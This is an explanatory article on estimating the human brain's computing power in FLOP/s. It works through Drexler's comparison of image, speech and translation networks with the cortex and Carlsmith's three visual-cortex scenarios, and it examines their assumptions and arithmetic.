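# Estimating the brain's computing power by comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex

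## What the comparison measures and how the calculation works

Estimates of the brain's computing power try to establish how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what a human brain does. One method starts from vision. Some neural networks sort photographs about as accurately as people do, and the operations they perform are easy to count. Dividing a network's operations per second by roughly the share of the brain that does the same job gives a figure for the whole brain. Eric Drexler published a calculation of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and thought it likely that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second equals or exceeds the brain. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open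 Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes another, with results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion.

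People forecasting AI wanted an estimate of the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, plotted the growth of computer hardware to find when it would match the brain. Both acknowledged the standard objection that hardware does nothing without software. Machine learning makes it possible to put numbers on this objection, because developers produce the software by training, which involves running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games in training. The computation needed to run a brain-like system is therefore a clue to the computation needed to create one, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his work to estimate when developers could afford the training.

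Later work adopted the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Cotra's estimate that a person performs about 10^24 FLOPs in the first thirty years of life. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this total is equivalent to running at 10^15 FLOP/s throughout. As one way to gauge how much more efficient training could become, the model compares that total with forecaster Tom Davidson's median estimate of 10^36 FLOPs for training a human-level AI. If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the ratio between the two totals is wrong by the same factor. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which asks how many digital minds there could be, also adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

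### The network and its test

Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the weights come in small grids called filters. The computer lays a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies the pixel values underneath by the weights, adds the products and records the total. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. The totals form a new grid, with high values where the picture contains the pattern the filter matches, such as a vertical edge. Each later layer slides its own filters over the grids from the layer before, so the second layer can pick out combinations of edges. A final stage turns the last grids into a score for each possible label.

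A typical input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. A filter three pixels square, covering all three colours, has 27 weights and is applied at about 50,000 positions, so it takes around 1.35 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. Layers have dozens or hundreds of filters, and networks have many layers, so the total grows quickly. *Ristretto* (2016), a study of how to shrink such networks for cheaper hardware, reports that the convolutional layers do more than 90% of the arithmetic. One run of the trained network, from image to label, is called a forward pass. In an ordinary network, the amount of arithmetic this takes depends on the network's design and the input size, not on what the picture shows.

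ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard test of image-recognition networks. The ImageNet competition used 1,000 categories, some as specific as individual dog breeds. The usual score is top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct label is among the five guesses that a network or a person gives for each photograph. Five guesses are allowed because the photographs often show several things, only one of which counts as the answer.

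### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. The signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Two routes lead on from V1. The dorsal stream handles motion quickly, while the ventral stream handles colour and fine detail more slowly. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* explains that the ventral stream is responsible for recognising objects. This stream runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT.

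Neurons further along this route respond to larger patches of the scene and to more complicated features. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives typical sizes for these patches. A V1 neuron near the centre of gaze covers 0.1 to 1 degree of the visual field and responds to simple features such as the orientation of an edge. V2 neurons cover 1.4 degrees and respond to features such as crosses and angles. V4 neurons cover 4.8 degrees and respond to curvature, and IT neurons cover 5.8 to 12 degrees and respond to whole shapes, faces and places. The term "visual cortex" usually includes V1 to V5 and IT, but researchers draw its border in different places, which affects their estimates of how much of the brain it occupies.

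Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex partly because their design draws on ideas about it. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, trace the layered design back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who proposed that V1 builds its more complex responses out of simpler ones. To test the resemblance, they showed two macaques 1,960 computer-made images of objects from seven categories, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded from 168 sites in IT. The objects varied in size, position and angle and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. The team then measured how well the categories could be told apart using the IT recordings and using the second-to-last layer of each of three convolutional networks. The best networks did about as well as the IT recordings, while simple models of V1 and V2 scored close to chance.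 This is good evidence that the networks and IT produce equally useful descriptions of an object seen at a glance, but, as the team acknowledged, it leaves open whether they do so by similar means.

### The functional method and its formula

A researcher using the functional method picks a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and measures how many FLOP/s the machine uses to do it. The researcher then multiplies that number by the ratio of the whole brain to the part. A researcher using the mechanistic method instead counts neurons, their spikes and the synapses that connect them, and adds up the FLOPs needed to model each.

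The mechanistic method's answer depends on how much biological detail the model has to include. Carlsmith, who puts most weight on this method, estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 figures for emulating a brain, which appear in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, are 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of spiking neurons, 10^22 for one that closely follows the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that adds their metabolism. The functional method avoids choosing a level of detail because it treats the tissue as a black box, but it requires a good idea of what the tissue does and how large a part of the brain it is. Moravec had earlier tried it on the retina, whose function looked simple enough to program.

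For image recognition the calculation comes down to one line:

**W = F × r × k ÷ (s × a)**

- F is the forward-pass cost, the FLOPs that the network needs for one image.
- r is the image rate, the number of images per second that a person is supposed to recognise.
- k is the human-level multiplier: how many times more FLOP/s a network would need to recognise images fully as well as a person.
- s is the visual cortex share, the fraction of the brain that the visual cortex (or V1 alone) makes up.
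- a is the matched fraction, the part of that region's capacity that goes on what the network does.
- W is the whole-brain figure, in FLOP/s.

The numbers in this example are invented. If a network needs 4 billion FLOPs per image and a person recognises five images a second, the network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run at human speed. If a network as good as a person would need fifty times as much computation, the requirement rises to 10^12 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex is a fifth of the brain and uses a twentieth of its own capacity for this kind of recognition, the network corresponds to one hundredth of the brain. The estimate for the whole brain is then a hundred times 10^12, or 10^14 FLOP/s.

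W rises in proportion to F, r and k. It falls as s or a rises, because the same amount of machine computation then corresponds to a larger part of the brain. So the more of the brain someone thinks object recognition uses, the less computation they should expect matching the whole brain to take. Errors multiply too, so a precise value for F helps little if a is a guess. For example, if k is three times too low and s and a are each three times too high, W is 27 times too low.

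The formula makes two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that k and a refer to the same task. Suppose the network recognizes a thousand kinds of object and a person recognizes many more. One can adjust k for the difference, by estimating the computation a bigger network would need, or adjust a, by crediting the existing network with a smaller share of the cortex's work. Adjusting both counts the difference twice and inflates W. The second assumption, which the calculation does not test, is that the rest of the brain takes about as much computation to match, per neuron or per gram, as the part under comparison.

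Estimates usually start with vision because neuroscientists understand it comparatively well and evolution has had a long time to make animals good at it. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, calls V1 "especially well-studied". The evolutionary history matters because the effort a brain puts into a task can be a very poor guide to the arithmetic the task requires. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great many spikes on something a computer does in one FLOP. Brains evolved to spot predators and food, not to do sums, so Carlsmith considers recognising objects a fairer test of what neural tissue can do.

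The remaining reason for using image recognition is that machines have matched human scores on it. *Ristretto* reported in 2016 that the latest ImageNet winners "even outperform human vision", but this was on one benchmark, and the human score is weak evidence. The figure Carlsmith uses, 94.9% top-five accuracy, comes from a single annotator who labelled 1,500 images. I also expect some selection bias, though it is hard to say how much, because researchers can only estimate the computation for tasks that computers already do, and those may be the tasks that suit computers best. If so, W will tend to be too low.

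### Enough, and not the least

If all the inputs are right, W is enough computation to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, though it's possible that nobody knows how to write that software. W need not be the smallest amount that would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by counting the bricks in the only existing one. If the old bridge has 100,000, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. The functional method may also overestimate the minimum for a second reason, because F is the computation used by a network that today's engineers have built, and they may find one that does the same task with less.

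People disagree about how far the minimum lies below the estimate for the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, an accurate estimate for the brain would also be near the minimum, but Carlsmith did not look into the claim. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, takes the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a human-level AI needs. It mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, believes absurdly little would be enough, and that a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude higher than the post's own figure.

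W also does not count operations in the brain, because brains do not do floating-point arithmetic. Estimates of this kind are often misread as if they did. For example, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith as estimating the computation "being performed in a human brain" and reports his answer as a range from 10^15 to 10^21. Carlsmith actually wrote that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. His 10^15 is therefore an amount that will probably be enough, not the low end of a range of measurements.

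The computation needed for training is counted separately. ResNet-152, an image network from 2015, takes about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a brain-like system might therefore not be nearly powerful enough to train one.

The formula also leaves out memory and bandwidth, the speed at which a machine moves data. Carlsmith assumes there is enough of both, but admits that they are often the real bottleneck. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Drexler is less concerned because he compares machines only with similar machines and brain tissue only with brain tissue, which he argues roughly builds bandwidth limits into the ratios. That seems fair as long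 as the brain's other work needs about as much data movement per FLOP as image recognition does.

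## Drexler's 2019 comparison of a petaflop machine with the brain

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) mainly argues that advanced AI will arrive as a growing collection of services built for particular tasks. The last of its forty sections compares computers with the brain to estimate how fast such software could run. A program with human-level skill might still work more slowly than a person if computers were too weak, which would limit its effect on the world. If computers were already more powerful than brains when the software arrived, a situation Drexler calls "hardware overhang", the effect could be much greater.

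Drexler compared the brain with a machine that performs 1 PFLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2017 Nvidia introduced a deep-learning computer that performed 0.96 PFLOP/s and cost $150,000, so 1 PFLOP/s was roughly what a laboratory could afford. A high-end gaming graphics card of that year performed about 0.01 PFLOP/s, and the supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight about 100. The choice of machine does not affect the estimate for the brain, because a machine ten times as powerful would have equalled ten times as many brains.

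### Two fractions and a ratio

The method needs a task that a neural network does about as well as people do. Drexler uses published figures for the network to work out how many FLOP/s it would use to do the task at human speed, then divides by 10^15. The result, written f_PFLOP, is the fraction of the petaflop machine's capacity that the task would use.

He then estimates the fraction of the brain that the same task would occupy. He uses "immediate neural activity", or INA, an informal measure of the brain activity that could be applied to a task. It includes current information processing but excludes the formation of long-term memories, because people and machines learn in such different ways. The fraction, f_INA, is the activity that neural tissue would need to perform the network's task, divided by all the activity in the brain at that time. If someone looking at a photograph is also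 listening, moving and planning dinner, the total includes the activity for those tasks too.

Dividing f_INA by f_PFLOP gives the ratio R, which is how many brains' worth of capacity the machine has. Suppose a task uses a tenth of the brain's activity and a hundredth of the machine's capacity. The brain could do ten such tasks at once and the machine could do a hundred, so the machine has the capacity of ten brains.

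Because each fraction compares quantities of the same kind, Drexler does not need to decide how many FLOPs equal one synapse firing. But he does have to estimate f_INA, which nobody can measure directly because no part of the brain performs exactly the network's task. He starts from the volume of cortex involved and judges how much of it the task would need.

The visual cortex occupies about 20% of the brain and devotes substantial resources to extracting features much as a convolutional network does. Drexler therefore thinks it would be difficult to defend a value of f_INA above 0.1 or below 0.001 for the network-like parts of early vision. He invites readers to try their own values, using their knowledge of neuroscience, introspection and judgement.

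### The image-recognition example

Drexler uses Inception, a convolutional network from Google that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. At ten images a second, the rate he takes as human-like, it needs about 10 GFLOP/s (10^10 FLOP/s), or 10^-5 of the petaflop machine's capacity. He gives only this per-second figure, not the FLOP per image, so his calculation uses the product of F and r.

Drexler takes the visual cortex to be more than 10% of the brain and supposes that Inception's work would need the equivalent of about 1% of the visual cortex, so f_INA, the fraction of the brain needed, is 10^-3. Inception uses 10^-5 of the petaflop machine's capacity. The ratio of the two fractions is 100, so the machine has the capacity of a hundred brains, and one brain is equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s. The general formula gives the same answer with F × r = 10^10, k = 1, s = 0.1 and a = 0.01.

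Drexler compares Inception, an ordinary ImageNet-class network, with the whole visual cortex rather than V1 alone. He credits the network with "high-level feature extraction", which is slightly different from naming objects. It means turning pixels into a description of the picture from which a short final step can pick the label. His 1% figure represents the neural activity needed to produce such a description.

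Drexler calls the resulting accuracy comparable to a person's. Carlsmith gives a top-five error of 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the Inception network in the 2014 ImageNet competition, on 1,500 photographs that a human annotator also labeled. The annotator's error was 5.1%, so "comparable" is a fair description.

Drexler introduces the 1% with an "if" and cites no measurement for it, so it is the least supported number in the example. It gives the least favourable result for the machine within his limits, because it makes f_INA 10^-3, the lowest value he thought defensible for early vision. At the highest value, 0.1, the ratio would be 10,000 and the whole-brain figure 10^11 FLOP/s. Inception's later layers go beyond early vision, however, so these limits may not apply exactly. Rounding the visual cortex's share of the brain matters less. If the share is 20%, as he says elsewhere, the 1% gives a ratio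 of 200 and a whole-brain figure of 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

### A human-level multiplier of 1

Nothing in this calculation scales the network up to full human performance. In the symbols of the general formula, f_PFLOP is F × r ÷ 10^15 and f_INA is s × a. Dividing the machine's 10^15 FLOP/s by the ratio gives:

**W = 10^15 ÷ R = F × r ÷ (s × a)**

This is the general formula with k set to 1.

Drexler can leave k out because he defines f_INA by the network's task, so whatever else a person can recognise counts as part of the brain's other work. He therefore doesn't have to guess how much computation a better network would need. He argues that a single number can capture all the ambiguity in the comparison, and that even loose limits on it support a conclusion. Carlsmith took up the approach from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who was partly inspired by Drexler. Unlike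 Drexler, Carlsmith estimates k and a separately.

With k at 1, the estimate assumes that the rest of the brain, including the visual abilities the network lacks, takes as much computation to match for its size as the part under comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brain uses another 1% of the visual cortex to recognise objects in odd lighting and at strange angles, and that a network would need a hundred times Inception's computation to do the same. Matching both abilities would take about 10^12 FLOP/s for 2% of the visual cortex, and the whole-brain figure would rise from 10^13 to about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Someone who doubts Drexler's result could accept his figures for Inception and still argue that machines need disproportionately more computation for the missing abilities.

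### Speech, translation and the retina

Drexler also compared the brain with networks for speech recognition and translation. Baidu's speech-recognition network, Deep Speech 2, needs about 1 GFLOP/s to transcribe speech as fast as someone talks. He supposes that the same task would take 10% of the relevant auditory and language areas, which probably make up more than 1% of the brain. Google's translation network needs about 100 GFLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. He finds it plausible that people use as much as 1% of their neural activity for work at the same level, which involves vocabulary, syntax and idiom but not broader understanding.

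| Task | Cost at human speed (FLOP/s) | Share of the machine | Share of brain activity | Ratio | Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Speech recognition | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Translation | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 |

Drexler cross-checked his result against Moravec's retina estimate, which is based on robot-vision programs that do a job similar to the retina's. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Moravec scaled up the computation these programs need from the volume of the retina to the volume of the brain. This gave 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which is about 1,000 per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He granted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but his figure is for very efficient programs that imitate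 what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Counting one instruction as one FLOP, Drexler gets a ratio of about 10 between the petaflop machine and the brain. He argues that a typical piece of brain is less active than a working retina of the same size, and that a reasonable correction for this would push the ratio above 100.

If a task took the same share of the brain as of the machine, the two would have equal capacity. For the machine to be weaker than a brain, Inception's kind of image recognition would have to use less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity. Spread evenly over Moravec's 100 billion neurons, that is the activity of a million of them. For speech recognition the threshold is a hundred thousand neurons. Drexler finds it implausible that a wide range of substantial tasks would all use so little. He concludes that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds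 the brain in raw computing capacity, and gives the ratio as about 10 or more. A ratio of 10 corresponds to a whole-brain figure of 10^14 FLOP/s. His image example gives a ratio ten times higher, so his conclusion leaves a margin.

The agreement between tasks is weaker evidence than three matching measurements would be, because Drexler chose all three brain fractions himself and all three networks do narrow versions of what people do. If he tends to credit narrow networks with too much neural activity, all the ratios are too high but still agree. Carlsmith converted the speech and translation examples into whole-brain figures and listed them beside his own estimates, but he did not vet them. Still, to overturn the conclusion, the image fraction would have to be more than a hundred times too big, and the speech fraction more than a thousand times.

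### Why he thought the fractions cautious, and what he doubted

Drexler thought that his brain fractions were probably too low, which would make the machine look weaker than it is. He based them on volumes of cortex, which don't reflect how active each area is. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, shows that different tasks raise activity in different places. If the visual cortex is busier than average while someone studies a picture, its share of the brain's activity is larger than its share of the volume, which raises f_INA and therefore the ratio.

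He compares this selective activity to a "mixture of experts", a neural network in which one component picks a few specialised sub-networks for each input and leaves the rest idle. This design can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. A brain that worked in a similar way would store many more skills than it used at once, and a machine would only have to match the part in use. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much caution it adds.

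Drexler's doubts mostly concern the neural side of the comparison. A convolutional network extracts features from an image much as human vision does, but he says the overlap "dwindles and disappears" at higher levels of processing. Some differences are potentially measurable, including field of view, resolution and effective frame rate. It is harder to decide which neural activity belongs to feature extraction, because even the early visual areas receive feedback from later ones, mixed with signals about context and attention. The ambiguity is worse for language, because transcribing speech involves both hearing and language, and Google's translation network has only a very limited representation of what a sentence means. He also rounded his numbers heavily to avoid any appearance of precision.

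Drexler also estimates that, on a 1 PFLOP/s machine, the image and speech networks would take hours to train (around 10^19 FLOPs) and the translation network would take weeks (around 10^21). People need months or years to learn the same skills. He acknowledges that the networks need enormous amounts of data and generalise poorly, problems that faster hardware does not fix. Training for broader skills could take far more computation, but developers can spread that computation over any number of copies of the finished system, so he does not think it undercuts his conclusion.

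### Reading the ratio the right way round

Readers can easily invert the ratio. In one online discussion of the report, a reader tentatively took "~10 or more" to mean that matching a brain requires 10 PFLOP/s or more. Another replied that a 1 PFLOP/s machine has the capacity of ten or more brains, so one brain corresponds to 0.1 PFLOP/s at most. The two readings differ by a factor of a hundred, at 10^16 and 10^14 FLOP/s. The image example shows that the second is right. If a brain were equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s, the thousandth of it that Drexler assigns to Inception's task would correspond to 10^13, but Inception needs only 10^10.

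A ratio below 1 means that the machine falls short of the brain. Drexler gives a ratio of 0.1 for Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the brain needs 10 PFLOP/s. Drexler also converts Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for emulating a brain, and gets ratios from 1, for a model of populations of neurons, down to 10^-7, for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour.

A ratio of 100 means that the machine could do a hundred brains' worth of comparable work at human speed, or one brain's worth faster, but only with software that can do the work and use the extra capacity. Drexler expected that, given such software, affordable machines would perform human-level tasks at superhuman speed.

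Four years later, Drexler revisited the report in light of large language models. He narrowed the conclusion slightly, saying that 1 PFLOP/s machines probably exceed the brain's capacity for inference (running a trained system, as opposed to training it). He thought that language models strengthened the case because they extend the comparison from perception and translation to more obviously cognitive work. He admitted that the method combines fuzzy comparisons into a single parameter and leaves room for other estimates, but he still considered the conclusion robust. He did not work out a brain fraction for language models. Their work would occupy much more of a brain than sorting photographs does, but they also need many more FLOP/s than Inception, so the ratio rises only if the brain fraction has grown by a larger factor than the FLOP/s.

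## Open Philanthropy's 2020 estimate from the visual cortex

Drexler's calculation sets the human-level multiplier to 1. Carlsmith's September 2020 version for Open Philanthropy sets it between 10 and 1,000, which is the main reason his figures for the brain are higher than Drexler's. Carlsmith also worked out three scenarios instead of one.

### From Amodei's arguments to a report

The report grew out of Open Philanthropy's discussion of arguments by Dario Amodei along the lines of the functional and mechanistic methods. Amodei also suggested the names for the two methods. The investigation then widened to four methods and conversations with more than thirty experts, and Carlsmith asks readers not to treat his discussion as representing Amodei's views. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, not neuroscience or computer science. He warns that he did not try to interview a representative sample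 of experts, and that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect the brain to need less computation.

Amodei proposed the central idea of the visual-cortex estimate, which is to treat networks trained on vision tasks as doing part of the visual cortex's job and compare them with V1. He considered V1 a cautious choice. A network that sorts photographs plausibly does some of the work of V2, V4 and IT as well, so comparing it with V1 alone matches it to too little tissue. That raises W, which is the safer error for anyone worried about underestimating the brain. Carlsmith used V1 in his highest scenario and the whole visual cortex in the other two.

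The optic nerve has several times as many fibres as a typical network has input values, so Amodei also suggested raising the estimate of the network's computation in proportion. He pointed out that a network does a lot of arithmetic with zeros, which suitable hardware could skip.

### The inputs and the reasons for them

Carlsmith chose EfficientNet-B2, which reaches about 95% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as the one human annotator. It needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image, which is low for that accuracy because its designers set out to minimise FLOPs. His count includes arithmetic with zeros, which he left out of his mechanistic estimate. The chipmaker Cerebras, which has an interest in the matter, says in a white paper he cites that 50 to 98% of the multiplications are wasted. If that is right, leaving them out here too would cut the visual-cortex figures by a factor of two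 to fifty.

The rate of ten images a second comes from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim* (2019), in which Shim, a neuroscientist, reports a fair amount of consensus that the human visual system can recognise about this many. Shim adds that this does not mean each image takes a tenth of a second to recognise. Carlsmith notes that people take much longer to choose an ImageNet label. At ten images a second, EfficientNet-B2 needs 10^10 FLOP/s, the same as Inception in Drexler's example.

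Carlsmith measures the size of V1 and the visual cortex by counting neurons. A 1995 estimate for V1 was about 300 million, but later counts in chimpanzees made him suspect that this was too low, possibly by a factor of ten. He therefore uses 300 million to 3 billion, or 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons. He found no good count for the whole visual cortex, so he uses roughly 1 to 10 billion, or 1 to 10%. Measuring by volume, mass, energy use or synapses instead might give larger percentages, which would make W smaller.

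The matched fraction is harder to estimate. No patch of cortex does only image classification, so the fraction doesn't clearly correspond to a volume or number of neurons. Carlsmith thinks the share of spikes or signalling energy that the task drives might be a loose guide. His three values are 10% of the visual cortex, 1% of the visual cortex, and 1% of V1. He did not go lower because researchers can detect similarities between the networks and the visual cortex with brain scans and electrodes, which would be hard to explain if the matched fraction were minute. He worries most that the question may not make sense, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

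Carlsmith considers values of 10, 100 and 1,000 for the human-level multiplier. The value of 10 roughly covers the gap between the network's 150,000 input values and the retina's million output fibres. The value of 100 is based on BiT-L, a larger network that uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and is better, though still imperfect, at classifying photographs unlike those in its training data. The value of 1,000 allows for a further tenfold increase over BiT-L, and Carlsmith says he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air". He calls his values for the matched fraction and the multiplier "very made-up" and lists better estimates of both as possible further work.

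### The three scenarios

The table sets out how Carlsmith combined these inputs. Every row starts from the same 10^10 FLOP/s for EfficientNet-B2.

| Scenario | Matched fraction (a) | Share of the brain's neurons (s × a) | Human-level multiplier (k) | Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1–1% | 10 | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 10^15–10^16 |
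| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

The formula W = F × r × k ÷ (s × a) reproduces all three results:

- Low: the multiplier raises 10^10 to 10^11 FLOP/s. Dividing by 0.01 gives 10^13, and dividing by 0.001 gives 10^14.
- Middle: the multiplier raises 10^10 to 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing by 0.001 gives 10^15, and dividing by 0.0001 gives 10^16.
- High: the multiplier raises 10^10 to 10^13 FLOP/s. Dividing by 0.0003 gives about 3 × 10^16, and dividing by 0.00003 gives about 3 × 10^17.

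The tenfold range within each row reflects only uncertainty about how many neurons the region has. The differences between rows come from the two made-up numbers. Carlsmith pairs his largest matched fraction with his smallest multiplier, and his smallest fraction with his largest multiplier. Within each pairing, both numbers push W in the same direction, so the rows lie further apart than they would with other pairings. For example, a multiplier of 10 with 1% of V1 would give 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a multiplier of 1,000 with 10% of the visual cortex would give 10^15 to 10^16. If there is no reason to think the errors in the two numbers are related, the answer is probably nearer the middle than the table suggests.

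The middle scenario is very close to Drexler's image example. Both start from 10^10 FLOP/s and 1% of the visual cortex, and Drexler's figure of 10% for the visual cortex's share of the brain is the top of Carlsmith's range. With that share, Carlsmith gets 10^15 FLOP/s and Drexler gets 10^13, entirely because of the multiplier of 100. With the lowest share in Carlsmith's range, his estimate is a thousand times Drexler's.

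The 1% means something different in each calculation, though. Drexler's is the neural activity needed to do what Inception does, while Carlsmith's is the capacity people use for recognition at their own level, which covers more categories and more difficult pictures. Human-level recognition should take more than Inception's task, so the two figures probably aren't both right, and neither man had a measurement that could show which one is. If Drexler's is right, Carlsmith's middle scenario is too high, but if Carlsmith's is right, Drexler's 1% is too large, which makes his estimate too low.

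### The argument from 0.1% of a model of 1% of V1

Carlsmith used these numbers mainly to check his mechanistic estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each spike at a synapse gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The same range allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires. He expects learning to fit within the range, and other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals, to add little.

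The mechanistic range could be far too low if some important process needs much more computation than it allows. Carlsmith observes that whole-brain figures substantially above 10^17 require a pessimistic assumption, that EfficientNet-B2 running at ten images a second uses about 0.1% of the FLOP/s of a model that would cover about 1% of V1. These are the inputs of the high scenario, since 0.1% corresponds to a multiplier of 1,000. He takes the need for such a pessimistic assumption as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

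Carlsmith's high scenario multiplies the network's computation by a thousand, to 10^13 FLOP/s, and assumes that this matches only 1% of V1, or 3 million to 30 million neurons. Both assumptions raise the estimate, yet it comes to roughly 300,000 to 3 million FLOP/s per neuron, about the same as the million per neuron at the top of his mechanistic range.

The arithmetic supports Carlsmith's claim, with some margin. With a multiplier of 1,000 and 1% of V1, W exceeds 10^17 only if V1 holds less than 1% of the brain's neurons, and he thought the lowest count for V1 was probably an underestimate. If V1 holds 3%, the multiplier must be 3,000 for W to reach 10^17 and 30,000 for it to reach 10^18. If V1 holds 0.3%, a multiplier of 300 is enough for 10^17, so the condition is a little easier to meet than he says.

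How much this rules out depends on what "far too low" means. If the matched fraction is still 1% of V1, the multiplier would have to be between 30,000 and 300,000 for the brain to need 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times the top of his range. For 10^21, it would have to be between 3 million and 30 million. The largest increase he could base on an actual network was BiT-L's factor of 100. His numbers are therefore some evidence against 10^21 but very little against 10^18.

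The multiplier is also the weakest part of the argument. Carlsmith says that 1,000 is not an upper bound, and he did not work out how much computing power a network would need to be as hard for people to fool as another person is. If human-level robustness required a network 100,000 times the size, the high scenario would give 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19.

The matched fraction looks safer, if it makes sense to estimate one at all. Carlsmith's notes include a loose calculation, based on how well image networks predict the activity of V1 neurons, that gives at least 7%. Using 7% of V1 instead of 1% would lower the high scenario to between 5 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^16. This is only mildly reassuring, because predicting some of a neuron's activity is different from doing some of its work.

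The choice of task could matter more than either. Object detection, which means finding and locating each object in a picture, takes more computation than labelling the whole picture. EfficientDet-D7, a detection network that was close to the best available in 2020 and designed to be efficient, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. At ten images a second and 1% of V1, it gives a whole-brain figure of 10^16 to 10^17 before any multiplier for human-level performance. A multiplier of 10 would raise that to between 10^17 and 10^18. Detection should occupy more of the visual cortex than classification, which would cancel part of the increase. Carlsmith says that using such a network as the baseline could add a few orders of magnitude, but he does not build a scenario on it.

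The overlap between the two ranges is poor evidence on its own. The three scenarios span a factor of 30,000 and rely on two guessed inputs, so they were almost certain to overlap the mechanistic range. The argument about 0.1% of a model is better because it shows how wrong the guesses would have to be. It is also nearly independent of the mechanistic method, since the two share only a rough count of the brain's neurons. But it only addresses whether the range is too low. The low scenario, taken at face value, implies that 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough, but Carlsmith does not use it to lower his estimate.

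### Its weight against the other methods

Carlsmith says he holds the estimates from image networks "even more lightly" than the mechanistic ones. The table lists his main results and his assessment of each.

| Method | Result (FLOP/s) | Carlsmith's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13–10^17 | Plausible, and the method he trusts most |
| Visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 | Weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low |
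| Retina, from Moravec's robot-vision programs | 10^12–10^15 | Incomplete, but possibly a useful ballpark |
| Retina, from networks that predict its output | 10^16–10^20 | Even weaker evidence, pointing to higher numbers |
| Energy limits | 10^19–7 × 10^21 | More than this is unlikely to be needed |
| Communication speed | 10^14 or less; 10^16–3 × 10^17 | Not checked, so little weight |

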